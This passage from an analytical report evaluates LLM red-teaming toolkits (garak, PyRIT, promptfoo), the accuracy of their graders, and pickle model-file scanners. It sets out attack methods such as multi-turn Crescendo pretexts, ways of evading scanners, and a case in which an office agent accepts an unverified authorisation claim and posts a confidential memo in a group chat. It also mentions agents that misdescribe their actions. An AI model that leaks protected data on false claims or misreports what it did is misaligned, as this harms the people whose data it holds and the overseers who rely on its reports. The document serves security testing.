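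Static attacks usually need fewer model calls than adaptive ones. A fixed prompt needs one call to the target for each reply. A five-turn adaptive attack with a model-based grader can require 15 calls, because each turn can involve the attacker model, the target and the grader. A large fixed set can still require many calls. RealToxicityPrompts, a research collection of prompts for provoking offensive text, is 3.7 gigabytes when compressed, so garak includes only the prompts most likely to succeed.

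Static attacks are also easier to repeat. The bank can send identical prompts to its assistant before and after a fix, although the replies will still vary. With adaptive attacks, the attacker model may write different messages each time, and its supplier may update or withdraw it between runs. Promptfoo reduces this problem by letting users generate tests once and rerun the same prompts. A saved multi-turn conversation is harder to reuse, because its later messages respond to replies that the target may not give again.

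Fixed prompts lose their value as developers learn to block them. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot". Published prompts may enter the training data of new models, which then score better even if they remain vulnerable to slightly different attacks. A good result on an old prompt set is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Garak's developers encountered the problem with their own adaptive probe, *atkgen*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on conversations in which people had drawn toxic replies from a chatbot. The probe drew toxic text from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0 percent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 percent for OPT 6.7B. But the conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset that many developers had already used to make their models safer. The garak team therefore made it possible to retrain the attack model on successful attacks from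 users' own scans.

The main reason to pay for attacks written by a model is that they can be tailored to the application. A general prompt set can test whether the bank's assistant will produce hate speech, but it won't contain a plausible story about a joint account. It would make sense for the bank to search for new weaknesses with generated or adaptive attacks, then keep the successful ones as fixed tests.

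### How the graders decide

The simplest graders look for particular strings of text. Some jailbreak prompts include an instruction to begin the answer with a marker, and garak's matching detector searches for that marker. String matching takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. However, it misses a model that complies without printing the marker, and it may flag one that repeats the marker while refusing.

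Other rule-based graders use an outside source. Language models writing code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. Garak's detector for this problem checks the names against public registries such as PyPI, which hosts Python packages.

Trained classifiers are more flexible than rules. For the atkgen test, Derczynski and colleagues used a small language model trained on comments labelled for toxicity, and counted any reply that scored above 0.5 as toxic. Such a classifier can recognise an insult it has never seen, but it detects only the type of content it was trained on.

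The most adaptable option is to have a general-purpose language model judge the reply. garak includes several such judges, which use Meta's Llama 3 70B (2024) unless the user chooses another model. The *Refusal* detector uses the model to check whether the target refused, and counts any other reply as a successful attack. The *Jailbreak* detector uses it to check whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. If a target answers "Sure, I can help with that" and then gives no help, the Refusal detector records a success and the Jailbreak detector records a failure. The two detectors can therefore give very different success rates for the same set of replies.

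A model-based judge requires an extra model call for every reply, and its verdicts can change if the user switches models. It can also lack the information it needs to grade a reply correctly. *LLM as a Judge*, an analysis by Burton, Shala and Das for the security company Trend Micro, found that model judges can miss invented software packages, which a registry lookup would catch. It also found that adversarial prompts can trick the judge. This is a particular risk in security testing, where the judge has to read text that an attack has influenced.

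In the bank's test, a search for the planted transaction would give clear proof of a leak if the assistant repeated the details exactly, but it would miss a reply that described the payment in general terms. A model-based judge could catch that reply, but it might also mistake an invented transaction for the real one. The bank could use both graders and have a person read the replies they grade differently.

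Garak's developers measure some of their detectors on labeled replies. *Detector Quality Metrics* reports each detector's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are real successes, and its *recall*, the share of real successes that it flags. The F1 score combines the two, and the developers rate a score above 0.8 as excellent and one of 0.2 or less as critical. Language models supplied some of the labels, so the labels may contain mistakes.

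### The attack success rate and its margin of error

The *attack success rate* is the share of graded attempts that the grader counts as successful. If it grades 100 of the bank's attempts and counts 12 as successful, the rate is 12 percent.

Another 100 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, because language models vary their replies. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of attempts *n* and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

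(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from about 7 to 20 percent. The assistant's true rate on attacks of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere in that range. For 120 successes in 1,000 attempts, the rate is still 12 percent, but the interval narrows to 10 to 14 percent.

Small test runs can therefore mislead. Suppose the bank changes its system prompt, repeats the 100 attempts and gets six successes instead of 12. Even if the change had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven. Promptfoo generates five tests per plugin by default, before strategies add variants. If all five attacks fail, the 95 percent interval for the success rate still extends to about 43 percent. Five tests may reveal a glaring weakness, but they can't show that a weakness is absent.

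In the published atkgen test, GPT-4 produced toxic replies 2.9 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 1.0 percent. Each model had twenty conversations of five exchanges, so the gap amounts to about two replies, far too few to conclude that GPT-4 was more vulnerable.

Cankurt notes that version 0.14.1 of garak added confidence intervals, using a method called the *bootstrap*. Garak now calculates them by default when it has at least 30 results. The bootstrap randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded results, with repeats allowed, and calculates its success rate. It does this many times, and a 95 percent interval is typically the range containing the middle 95 percent of the rates. The method works poorly when no attack succeeds, because every new sample then consists entirely of failures and a plain bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero. By contrast, the Wilson interval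 for zero successes in 100 attempts extends to almost 4 percent.

Both methods can understate the uncertainty when a tool sends each prompt several times, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. Suppose 100 attempts consist of 20 prompts with five replies each. If replies to the same prompt almost always agreed, the 100 attempts would provide little more information than 20, and the Wilson interval around 12 percent would widen to roughly 4 to 33 percent. The bank would learn more by adding prompts than by collecting extra replies to the same ones.

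Grader errors add to the uncertainty. If a grader catches 80 percent of real successes and wrongly counts 5 percent of failed attacks as successes, an observed success rate of 12 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 9 percent. Garak's intervals allow for such errors if its developers have measured the detector's accuracy. Otherwise, the calculation assumes the detector is perfect.

A low success rate can still mean a serious weakness, because an attacker can keep trying. Garak therefore also reports *hit@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over all prompts. If a prompt succeeds once in five replies, hit@1 is 20 percent, hit@3 is 60 percent and hit@5 is 100 percent. The 100 percent means only that the prompt worked at least once during the test, and five new attempts might all fail. For the bank, hit@5 may still be the more useful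 number, because a customer who is refused can ask again and one leak is enough to do harm.

Sampling error also affects pass-or-fail tests. An engineer using RAMPART might run a test ten times and require the agent to act safely in at least eight runs. An agent that acts safely only 70 percent of the time would still pass about 38 percent of these tests, while one that acts safely 90 percent of the time would fail about 7 percent. More runs would reduce both kinds of mistake but make every code change slower and more expensive to test.

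## Controlled tests of model-file scanners

In a controlled test, researchers run a scanner on files they have already sorted into malicious and harmless, then count its mistakes. The main measures are *recall*, the share of malicious files it flags, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless files it flags. Published results for the same scanner can differ widely. Fickling's recall ranged from 2 to 100 percent, depending on who ran the test.

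### The PickleBall files

Several teams have reused a set of files that Kellas and colleagues assembled in 2025 to evaluate PickleBall, their restricted loader. The set contains 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious files, some real and some synthetic. Ali and Case ran four scanners on these files to compare them with ModelShield, their own tool, which loads a model and monitors what it does. They published the results in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026).

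| Tool and version | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 75 | 16 | 89% | 6% |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 79 | 16 | 94% | 6% |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 82 | 91 | 98% | 36% |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 2 | 252 | 2% | 100% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 56% | 0% |

ModelScan's totals are the same as those Kellas and colleagues reported in 2025. They traced its nine misses to three causes. Five files called functions missing from the denylist, three loaded further content that a static scan could not inspect, and one had its malicious code after the point where ModelScan stopped reading. The unchanged totals suggest that later releases did not close these gaps, even though the files were public.

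ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16 false alarms, all from legitimate uses of `getattr`, so the false-alarm rate depends on which models are scanned. YOLO models make up a quarter of the harmless files, and a company that used only YOLO models would probably see a rate far above 6 percent.

ModelAudit caught the most malicious files of the four scanners but flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Ali and Case found that it mistook ordinary collections of weights for a known vulnerability, warned about vulnerabilities based on version numbers, and misread some parameter names as dangerous functions. A later release could fix these errors without weakening detection. Their reference list credits ModelAudit to the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton instead of Promptfoo, so they may have tested a copy rather than Promptfoo's original.

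The set is too small to rank scanners with similar scores. The 95 percent interval for recall runs from about 81 to 94 percent for ModelScan and from 87 to 97 percent for PickleScan, so the four-file gap between them could be due to chance.

### Malicious files that do no harm

ModelShield reports a file only if it detects the file doing something harmful, and it missed 37 of the 84. Ali and Case examined each miss and found that 16 of the files only print text. Four write harmless files with names such as "test.txt", and four more fail before they do anything, for example because of a syntax error. Others need Windows or software that the test machine lacked. One, a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, contains no malicious code. Qin and colleagues inspected the same model, ran it in isolation and agreed that it was harmless. Excluding that model, ModelAudit missed only one of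 83 malicious files.

A scanner should still flag most of the print-only files, because loading them runs code that isn't needed to rebuild the model, and an attacker could replace the printed message with a command that steals passwords. But people who make such files usually want to demonstrate a weakness, so they have less reason than a real attacker to hide the code. A scanner's recall on these files may therefore overstate its recall on files made to avoid detection.

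The definition of "malicious" also affects how ModelShield compares with the scanners. Ali and Case emphasise that ModelShield reported all the harmful behaviour it observed, but they acknowledge that all 37 files count as misses for the system as a whole and recommend using static scanners alongside it.

### Files that a scanner cannot read

If a scanner crashes on a malicious file, the tester can count the crash as a miss, because the scanner gave no warning, or leave the file out of the results, because the scanner gave no verdict.

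*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a scanner's measured recall can depend on whether unfinished scans count as misses. The researchers work at eBay and had no scanner of their own to promote. They made 145 groups of pickle and PyTorch files, labelling 70 malicious and 65 harmless and leaving ten deliberately malformed groups unlabelled. ModelScan 0.8.6 reached a verdict on 67 of the 135 labelled groups, and every verdict was correct, so its recall on those groups was 100 percent. But it failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. If these count as misses, its recall falls to 31 percent.

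Which figure applies depends on how a company handles incomplete scans. Blocking every file without a completed scan would have stopped all 70 malicious groups, along with 20 harmless ones that ModelScan also failed to finish scanning. If the company blocked only files with a reported problem, 48 malicious groups would have got through.

ModelAudit 0.2.52 reached a verdict on all 135 labelled groups and flagged all 70 malicious ones, but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Lan and colleagues had built many of the harmless files with custom code for rebuilding objects, which resembles the code attackers use. ModelAudit's 36 percent false-alarm rate on the PickleBall files suggests that ordinary models should be flagged less often.

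When Qin and colleagues tested their scanner, DITTO, in October 2026, they reported separately how many files each scanner could open. Their test set, PickleBench, has 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner opened.

| Scanner | Files opened (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79%) | 4.9% | 8.4% |
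| PickleScan | 1,033 (98%) | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 (99%) | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleBench is not fully independent evidence, because 83 of its 92 malicious files come from the PickleBall set. The other nine are the seven archives and two import-by-number files that Qin and colleagues used to expose weaknesses in existing scanners. The harmless files may also be unusually hard to scan. Most came from popular Hugging Face repositories but had no valid scan result on the site, and ModelScan could not open about 30 percent of these. It would probably open a larger share of ordinary downloads.

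PickleScan's false-positive rate was 29 percent in this test but 6 percent in Ali and Case's. The added files do not fully explain the difference, since the published rates imply that PickleScan flagged about 95 of the harmless PickleBall files here, compared with 16 in the other test. The likely reason is PickleScan's middle category for unfamiliar imports. Qin and colleagues counted these warnings as detections, while Ali and Case apparently counted only imports that PickleScan called dangerous. This would also explain why PickleScan missed no malicious files in this test but five in Ali and Case's.

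DITTO's figures in the table are averages over three runs with a DeepSeek model as the judge. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The 24 missed files were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message, so this score also depends partly on whether such files count as attacks.

### An outlying result from SafePickle

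Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (February 2026) reached much harsher conclusions about ModelScan in *SafePickle*. Their own detector, also called SafePickle, learns from labelled examples how often each pickle instruction occurs in malicious and harmless files. They tested it on 727 files that they collected from Hugging Face and labelled by hand, and then on the PickleBall set.

Ohayon and colleagues reported that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in both sets. Two other teams each counted only 16 false alarms among the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall set. The difference probably comes from how Ohayon and colleagues ran ModelScan or read its output. They treated any number above zero in its "Total Issues" field as a detection. Other researchers cannot easily trace the cause because the experiment code is proprietary.

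PickleScan 0.0.30 also flagged all the harmless files in the team's own collection, but only about 7 percent of those in the PickleBall set. The harmless files in the team's collection may therefore have looked unusually suspicious, which would inflate every scanner's false-positive rate.

Ohayon and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that SafePickle consistently outperforms existing scanners. When they trained SafePickle on their collection and tested it on the PickleBall files, its best version caught 93 percent of the malicious files and flagged 39 percent of the harmless ones. PickleScan did better on both measures, catching 97 percent of the malicious files and flagging 7 percent of the harmless ones.

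PickleBall, ModelShield, DITTO and SafePickle all come from academic papers that compare a new tool with existing ones. Each team chooses the files, the settings and how to treat crashes, and knows its own tool better than its rivals. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but findings that several teams share, such as ModelScan's 16 false alarms, deserve more weight, as do tests by people with no tool to promote. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the SANS Institute, tested Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and Python's pickletools on clean and altered models in three formats. Some tools flagged too many harmless models, while others let altered files through in particular formats. Nice concluded that relying on a single tool to accept or reject models is "brittle".

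### The makers' own tests

Soon after releasing its scanner, ModelAudit, Promptfoo compared it with ModelScan. Webster's *ModelAudit vs ModelScan* describes the test, which used 11 files Promptfoo had made: five pickles, three configuration files, two archives and one file in PMML, a text format for models. In June 2025, ModelAudit 0.1.0 analysed all 11 files and reported 16 issues in eight of them. ModelScan 0.8.5 analysed six files and reported one issue in each of three.

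The issue counts exaggerate the difference. For a pickle that runs a system command, ModelScan reported one issue, the dangerous function, while ModelAudit reported two, the function and the instruction that calls it. The file counts are a fairer comparison, but ModelScan doesn't read configuration files or PMML, so it could not have found anything in four of the 11 files. That matters to a company that needs those formats checked, but it is little evidence of which scanner is better at finding malicious code in pickles.

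The test also could not measure false alarms, because Webster identifies only one of the files as a benign model. This matters because, in Ali and Case's larger test, ModelAudit caught seven more malicious files than ModelScan but flagged 75 more harmless ones.

Trail of Bits reported far better results for Fickling's machine-learning check in September 2025. The check caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the safe ones. The safe files came from public Hugging Face repositories, and the company made the malicious ones by injecting harmful code.

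An allowlist is almost certain to do well on malicious files of this kind, because injected code has to import something. The 99 percent figure is harder to interpret, because the announcement doesn't say whether the safe test files were separate from the 3,000 that Trail of Bits used to build the list. If they overlapped, the test partly measured whether the list covered files the company had already examined.

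Models from less common libraries would probably fail more often. PyTorch's weights-only loader rejected 95 of the 252 harmless PickleBall models, including every model from flair and YOLO. The Trail of Bits check uses a different allowlist that covers more libraries, so it should reject fewer, but 99 percent may be too optimistic for such a varied set.

### Why Fickling's results conflict

| Test | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Check used | Files Fickling could not read |
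|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 100% | 1% | Machine-learning allowlist | Not reported |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files | 88% | 43% | Generic | Probably left out |
| Lan and colleagues | 60 of 60 | 50 of 50 | Not stated | Left out |
| Qin and colleagues | 82 of 83 | 99.5% | Generic | Left out |
| Ali and Case | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 | Not stated | Apparently counted as misses if malicious |

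The last two rows conflict most strikingly, because both teams used the PickleBall files. Qin and colleagues' figures imply that Fickling opened all of these files and caught 82 of the 83 that the team considered malicious. Ali and Case found that it caught two of 84. The choice of samples can't explain such a large difference.

The likely explanation is that Fickling did not reach the pickle data in Ali and Case's test. They report that it failed to read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. CERN's *fickling 0.1.11*, a copy of the documentation for the release they used, lists PyTorch support as an optional extra. A tester who installs only the basic package, or gives Fickling an archive without unpacking it, may get an error instead of a verdict. Another of Ali and Case's experiments supports this explanation, since the same release detected all 15 malicious files in a group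 that varied the dangerous function, but only three of ten in a group that varied how the file packaged or encoded its pickle data.

The treatment of errors makes the result even harder to interpret. Ali and Case seem to have counted Fickling's failure on archives as a miss when the file was malicious. The harmless set consists largely of PyTorch models, so many of those files should have caused the same failure, yet Ali and Case count all 252 as flagged. They may have scored errors on harmless files as alarms, which would give Fickling the worst possible result on both sets. Either way, the 2 percent figure mostly reflects Fickling's inability to read the files in this setup, and is weak evidence of how well it recognises malicious code.

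Ohayon and colleagues may have had a similar problem. The percentages they report for Fickling on their own collection are consistent with verdicts on at most 154 of the 727 files, which suggests that they left out the many files on which Fickling failed.

The reported false-alarm rates also conflict, with Trail of Bits reporting 1 percent and Qin and colleagues 99.5 percent. Trail of Bits tested the machine-learning allowlist, while Qin and colleagues used the generic check, which rejects nearly all real models. The machine-learning check was already available in version 0.1.11, but none of the outside teams reports using it. Trail of Bits documents the two checks separately, and only the generic one has a command for scanning a file directly, so a researcher scanning hundreds of files from the command line would naturally choose it.

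For ordinary models, the machine-learning check is much more likely to be usable, but the evidence for its accuracy comes from its maker.

### How maintainers respond to failures

Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past these scanners. Maintainers usually respond by adding the functions involved to a blocklist or fixing the code that misread the file. Positive Technologies' vulnerability record *PT-2026-23875 · Pypi · Fickling* (2026) includes a typical reply to a report about Fickling's generic check. The maintainers wrote that the analysis worked as intended and that they had added the few potentially unsafe modules to the blocklist. That addition protects users only against the reported method.

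Some failures come from crashes, which maintainers can look for systematically. Cisco, a networking company that sells a model-file scanner as part of its AI Defense product, built a free tool called pickle-fuzzer for this purpose. Fuzzing a pickle scanner with random data works poorly because the scanner rejects most of it immediately. Pickle-fuzzer instead tracks the pickle machine's state and chooses each instruction from those valid at that point. The resulting files are valid enough to reach the deeper parts of a scanner's code, where their unusual contents can expose mistakes. The tool can generate thousands of files per second.

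Cisco first tested its own scanner and quickly found unusual files that made it crash or stop early. Cisco then found similar faults in ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan. When it uploaded two sample files to Hugging Face, several of the site's scans stayed queued indefinitely, but ClamAV, a general antivirus program, marked both as suspicious.

Cisco reported the faults and describes two of the three maintenance teams as very responsive. Fickling 0.1.5 and PickleScan 0.0.32 contain the fixes, but Cisco does not mention a fixed version of ModelScan. Such fixes can change a scanner's results, so a test applies only to the versions it used. Ohayon and colleagues, for instance, ran PickleScan 0.0.30, which predates the fixes.

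### What a clean scan shows

A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing its list forbids in the data it read, and the user's software may load data that the scanner didn't read. A clean result from an allowlist scanner is stronger evidence of safety than one from a denylist scanner, because an allowlist scanner rejects unfamiliar functions. DefectDojo, a system that collects findings from many security tools, does not import Fickling's "likely safe" verdict. Its documentation describes the verdict as an absence of evidence and "not a clean bill of health".

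If one file in 1,000 is malicious and ModelScan performs as it did on the PickleBall files, a clean scan would lower the chance that a file is malicious to about one in 8,700. Only about one in 70 flagged files would be malicious.

This calculation assumes that real attackers' files are as easy to detect as those in the test. All these scanners are free, so an attacker can download them and keep changing a file until it passes, as Ali and Case assume attackers do. A clean result provides almost no reassurance against such an attacker, who publishes a file only once it passes. Scanning is more useful against attackers who reuse known methods or do not test their files.

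A clean scan is also weak evidence of how a model will behave, since the model may still have a backdoor in its weights or give harmful answers.

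## Controlled tests of LLM attack toolkits

Attack toolkits are harder to test than model-file scanners. Researchers can sort files into malicious and harmless before scanning them, but with a toolkit they must wait until it has sent its attacks, then read the model's replies and decide which attacks worked. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues did this at Fujitsu for *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), which they believed was the first hands-on comparison of several toolkits.

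Researchers tested garak 0.9.0.14.post1, PyRIT 0.2.2.dev0, Giskard 2.14.4 and CyberSecEval. Giskard comes from a company of the same name, and CyberSecEval is Meta's test suite, mainly for models that write code. They used about 5,000 prompts and four models: Llama 3 8B, Command-R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They labelled 1,045 responses by hand and compared the labels with the graders' verdicts.

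Results for a single model varied widely between toolkits. These are the jailbreak results for GPT-4o:

| Toolkit | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Grader's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

Each toolkit sent its own prompts, so differences in their results reflect the attacks as well as the graders. A jailbreak rate for GPT-4o therefore means little unless the reader knows which toolkit produced it.

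Brokman and colleagues measured the error rate in recognising successful attacks across 40 combinations of toolkit, attack type and model. The highest rate was 37 percent, for garak's attempts to make Command-R continue biased or offensive text.

The study ranked PyRIT's graders as the most reliable, but that ranking is uncertain. Several of PyRIT's reported margins of error are 0.2 percent or less, yet a single mistake among the 165 labelled PyRIT items would be 0.6 percent. The reported figures may be fractions mistaken for percentages.

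One grader mistook the word "unethical" for a sign of refusal, although the model had used it while agreeing to a request. Another expected a marker followed by a colon and missed a reply without the colon. Graders based on language models also made mistakes. One counted a reply as a refusal even though it also contained the harmful answer. The team excluded replies where it was debatable whether the attack had succeeded, so graders probably make more mistakes in ordinary use.

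These results are for software from the second half of 2024. Since then, garak has reached version 0.18.0 and PyRIT version 1.2.1. An example metrics file in garak's documentation, dated January 2026, lists 38 detectors whose accuracy the developers have measured, but others still have no score. AppSec Santa lists a new refusal detector in garak 0.15.0.

### A second test of garak's graders

In March 2026, Fujitsu researchers studied garak again in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026), varying only the grader. They used garak 0.13.2 to collect about 23,000 replies from Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, then graded each reply with both garak's default grader and Grok-4.1. The two graders disagreed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them.

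To estimate which grader was right, the team had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in those 22 categories. The table shows how often each grader agreed with GPT-5.2's labels in some of those categories.

| Attack category | garak's default grader | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Unrestricted-persona jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
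| Encoded requests | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Recall of training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The default grader's 2 percent agreement on misleading claims is too low to result from random mistakes, since a grader that guessed would agree far more often. GPT-5.2 and garak's detector probably used nearly opposite definitions of success, so the figure doesn't show which of them was right.

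The reference labels also have limits. GPT-5.2's labels matched those of a human annotator, the study's first author, on 93 percent of 200 replies. But GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 both judged attacks by a general written rubric, which may have made them more likely to agree with each other than with a rule-based detector.

Users may not need to replace every grader. Replacing only the few where a replacement would help most raised agreement from 72 to 82 percent and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing all the graders added $5.25 and gave slightly lower agreement than replacing 17 of them, because the default graders did better in four categories.

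### What grader error does to a score

A grader's *specificity* is the share of failed attacks that it correctly counts as failures, which is one minus its false-positive rate. The reported success rate combines the real successes that the grader catches with the failures that it wrongly counts:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

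true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a toolkit reports that 12 percent of attacks on a bank's assistant succeeded, and its grader has a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true rate is then about 3 percent. Of 1,000 attacks, about 29 succeed. The grader catches 23 of them and wrongly counts 97 failed attacks as successes, so about four in five of the reported successes are false.

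Small changes in specificity have a large effect on the estimated true rate. Raising specificity to 0.95 gives the 9 percent calculated earlier, while lowering it to 0.88 implies that no attacks succeeded. If the bank measured specificity on 100 failed attacks and the grader got 90 right, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.94. Any true rate from zero to about 9 percent would then be plausible. The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new target as on the labelled replies, which may not hold if the new model words its refusals differently.

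*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the pattern-matching graders included in most toolkits detect about 90 percent of real successes but also count about 30 percent of failures as successes. If 5 percent of attacks really succeeded, such a grader would report a 33 percent success rate, and only about one in seven reported successes would be real.

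Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. If a grader with a specificity of 0.9 grades five harmless replies, it has a 41 percent chance of flagging at least one, assuming its mistakes are independent. An attack that is repeated until the grader reports a success can therefore score well by exploiting the grader's mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), best-of-N, which tries many variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after a correction for the grader's false positives.

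Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight graders on identical replies from Llama-2 and Llama-3. The graders came from research papers and included the main types found in toolkits. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 replies by hand and counted 48 successes, or 4.6 percent. The results for four of the graders show how different kinds of error affect the total:

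| Grader | Real successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's overall attack success rate was only one percentage point too high because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. However, 45 of the 58 attacks it reported as successful had failed. A developer who used its findings to decide what to fix would have spent most of their time on failed attacks.

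The choice of grader can also change which model looks safer. With the HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 looked more vulnerable, at 4.4 percent against 1.9 percent for Llama-3. With OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 looked worse, at 7.7 percent against 3.5 percent. The human labels showed little difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger reversal in another jailbreak test. A rule-based grader put the success rates at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put them at 64 percent and 36 percent.

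Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an absurd joke. This answer is not a refusal, but it is unlikely to deceive anyone. The hand labels are also limited, because they reflect one person's judgement under one written definition.

### Attacks on working agents

All the tests so far graded text, which is not enough for an agent, because it may describe a harmful action as innocent or claim to have done something it hasn't. In November, *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that checks what the agent actually did. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and received no company funding for the project.

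GreyZone consists of 46 attack scenarios in ten existing open-source applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent, an online shop and a smart-home system. Each scenario specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker can access and which security rule the agent must follow. After the attack, a separate program determines the result by searching the application's logs and data for a violation of that rule, regardless of the toolkit's own verdict. In a scenario about unauthorised refunds, for example, it checks for payments newly marked as refunded.

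Zhou and colleagues tried promptfoo 0.122.2 on two scenarios. Both runs used its version of the multi-turn attack Crescendo.

In the first run, promptfoo posed as a colleague on a software project and tried to get a coding agent called Letta Code to reveal a secret key. It sent all ten messages the scenario allowed, and none of the replies contained the key. The agent refused to reveal the key but agreed to run some login tests and report the results. Promptfoo used one of these results as a new pretext for asking, and the agent refused again.

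The second run involved Clawith, an office platform with several agents. One agent held a confidential memo about a company takeover. The attacker could not contact that agent but could write to a second agent that had access to it. The second agent refused at first. It later accepted a false claim of authorisation without checking it, fetched the memo's three protected details and posted them in the group chat. The attack took five messages, the maximum allowed. The logs and the chat confirmed the leak.

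These two runs provide little evidence of how promptfoo compares with other toolkits. GreyZone has adapters for promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam, but Zhou and colleagues ran only promptfoo and report only one run of each scenario. The runs differed in application, agent model and message limit, so the reason for the different outcomes is unclear. The runs also don't show how accurate promptfoo's grader is, because Zhou and colleagues do not report its verdicts.

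The benchmark simulates some parts, such as a trading service and an email system, but preserves much of what an attacker would face in a real application, including the permissions and the route by which a message reaches the agent.

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance assessed PyRIT for this kind of work together with the OWASP AI Exchange, a community project on AI security. It rated PyRIT's support for multi-turn attacks, altered prompts and automatic scoring as complete, but its support for testing tool misuse as only partial, because PyRIT has access only to what an agent writes about its tools. PyRIT also could not track an agent's internal state or test several agents together. In the Clawith scenario, PyRIT on its own could have flagged the memo's details in the chat, but would not have detected how one agent obtained them from another.

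The assessment is mainly a review of features. It gives PyRIT scores such as 80 percent for testing agents through prompts and 40 percent for checking the surrounding system, but does not show how it calculated them. It also does not report how many weaknesses PyRIT found or missed. Some of the gaps it describes may have closed, because it uses component names from older releases. For instance, it lists the lack of an official attack library, but PyRIT 1.2.1 includes a scanner with ready-made attacks.

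### An agent that runs the tests

Some companies now use an AI agent to choose and run the attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes such an agent from Dreadnode. All three authors work for the company, so they have a commercial interest in the result. A user described the aims in ordinary language, and the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours.

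Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85 percent, but their own breakdown doesn't support it. They classified 401 of 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals, which gives a success rate of 62 percent even with partial jailbreaks included. The 85 percent matches the 573 "findings" that the product recorded, 152 more than the full and partial jailbreaks combined. The product also rated exactly 152 findings as low severity, so the reported rate probably includes 152 refusals counted as successes.

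Even the lower figure depends on one model, Kimi K2, which both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The study reports no comparison of its verdicts with human labels. Each attack averaged more than 11 attempts, so the judge had many chances to produce a false positive. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their product lets a person correct the verdicts.

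They claim in their subtitle that the agent reduces the work from weeks to hours, also without a controlled comparison. They timed the agent but did not give the same task to human experts or to someone using PyRIT or garak.

### When a test finds nothing

If a toolkit finds no weakness, the target may be secure or the attacks may have been too weak. With a limit of four messages instead of five, the Clawith run would have ended without a leak, and a tester could easily have concluded that the agent was secure, although it had the same weakness.

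Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's defences. A message may never reach the agent, or the run may time out. GreyZone records such failures separately from completed attacks. The model that writes the attacks may also refuse to help, and the Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT users must keep working to get around these refusals. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, PyRIT can use uncensored versions of powerful models as attackers. Users without such models may have to use a weaker attacker, which may make the target look safer than it is.

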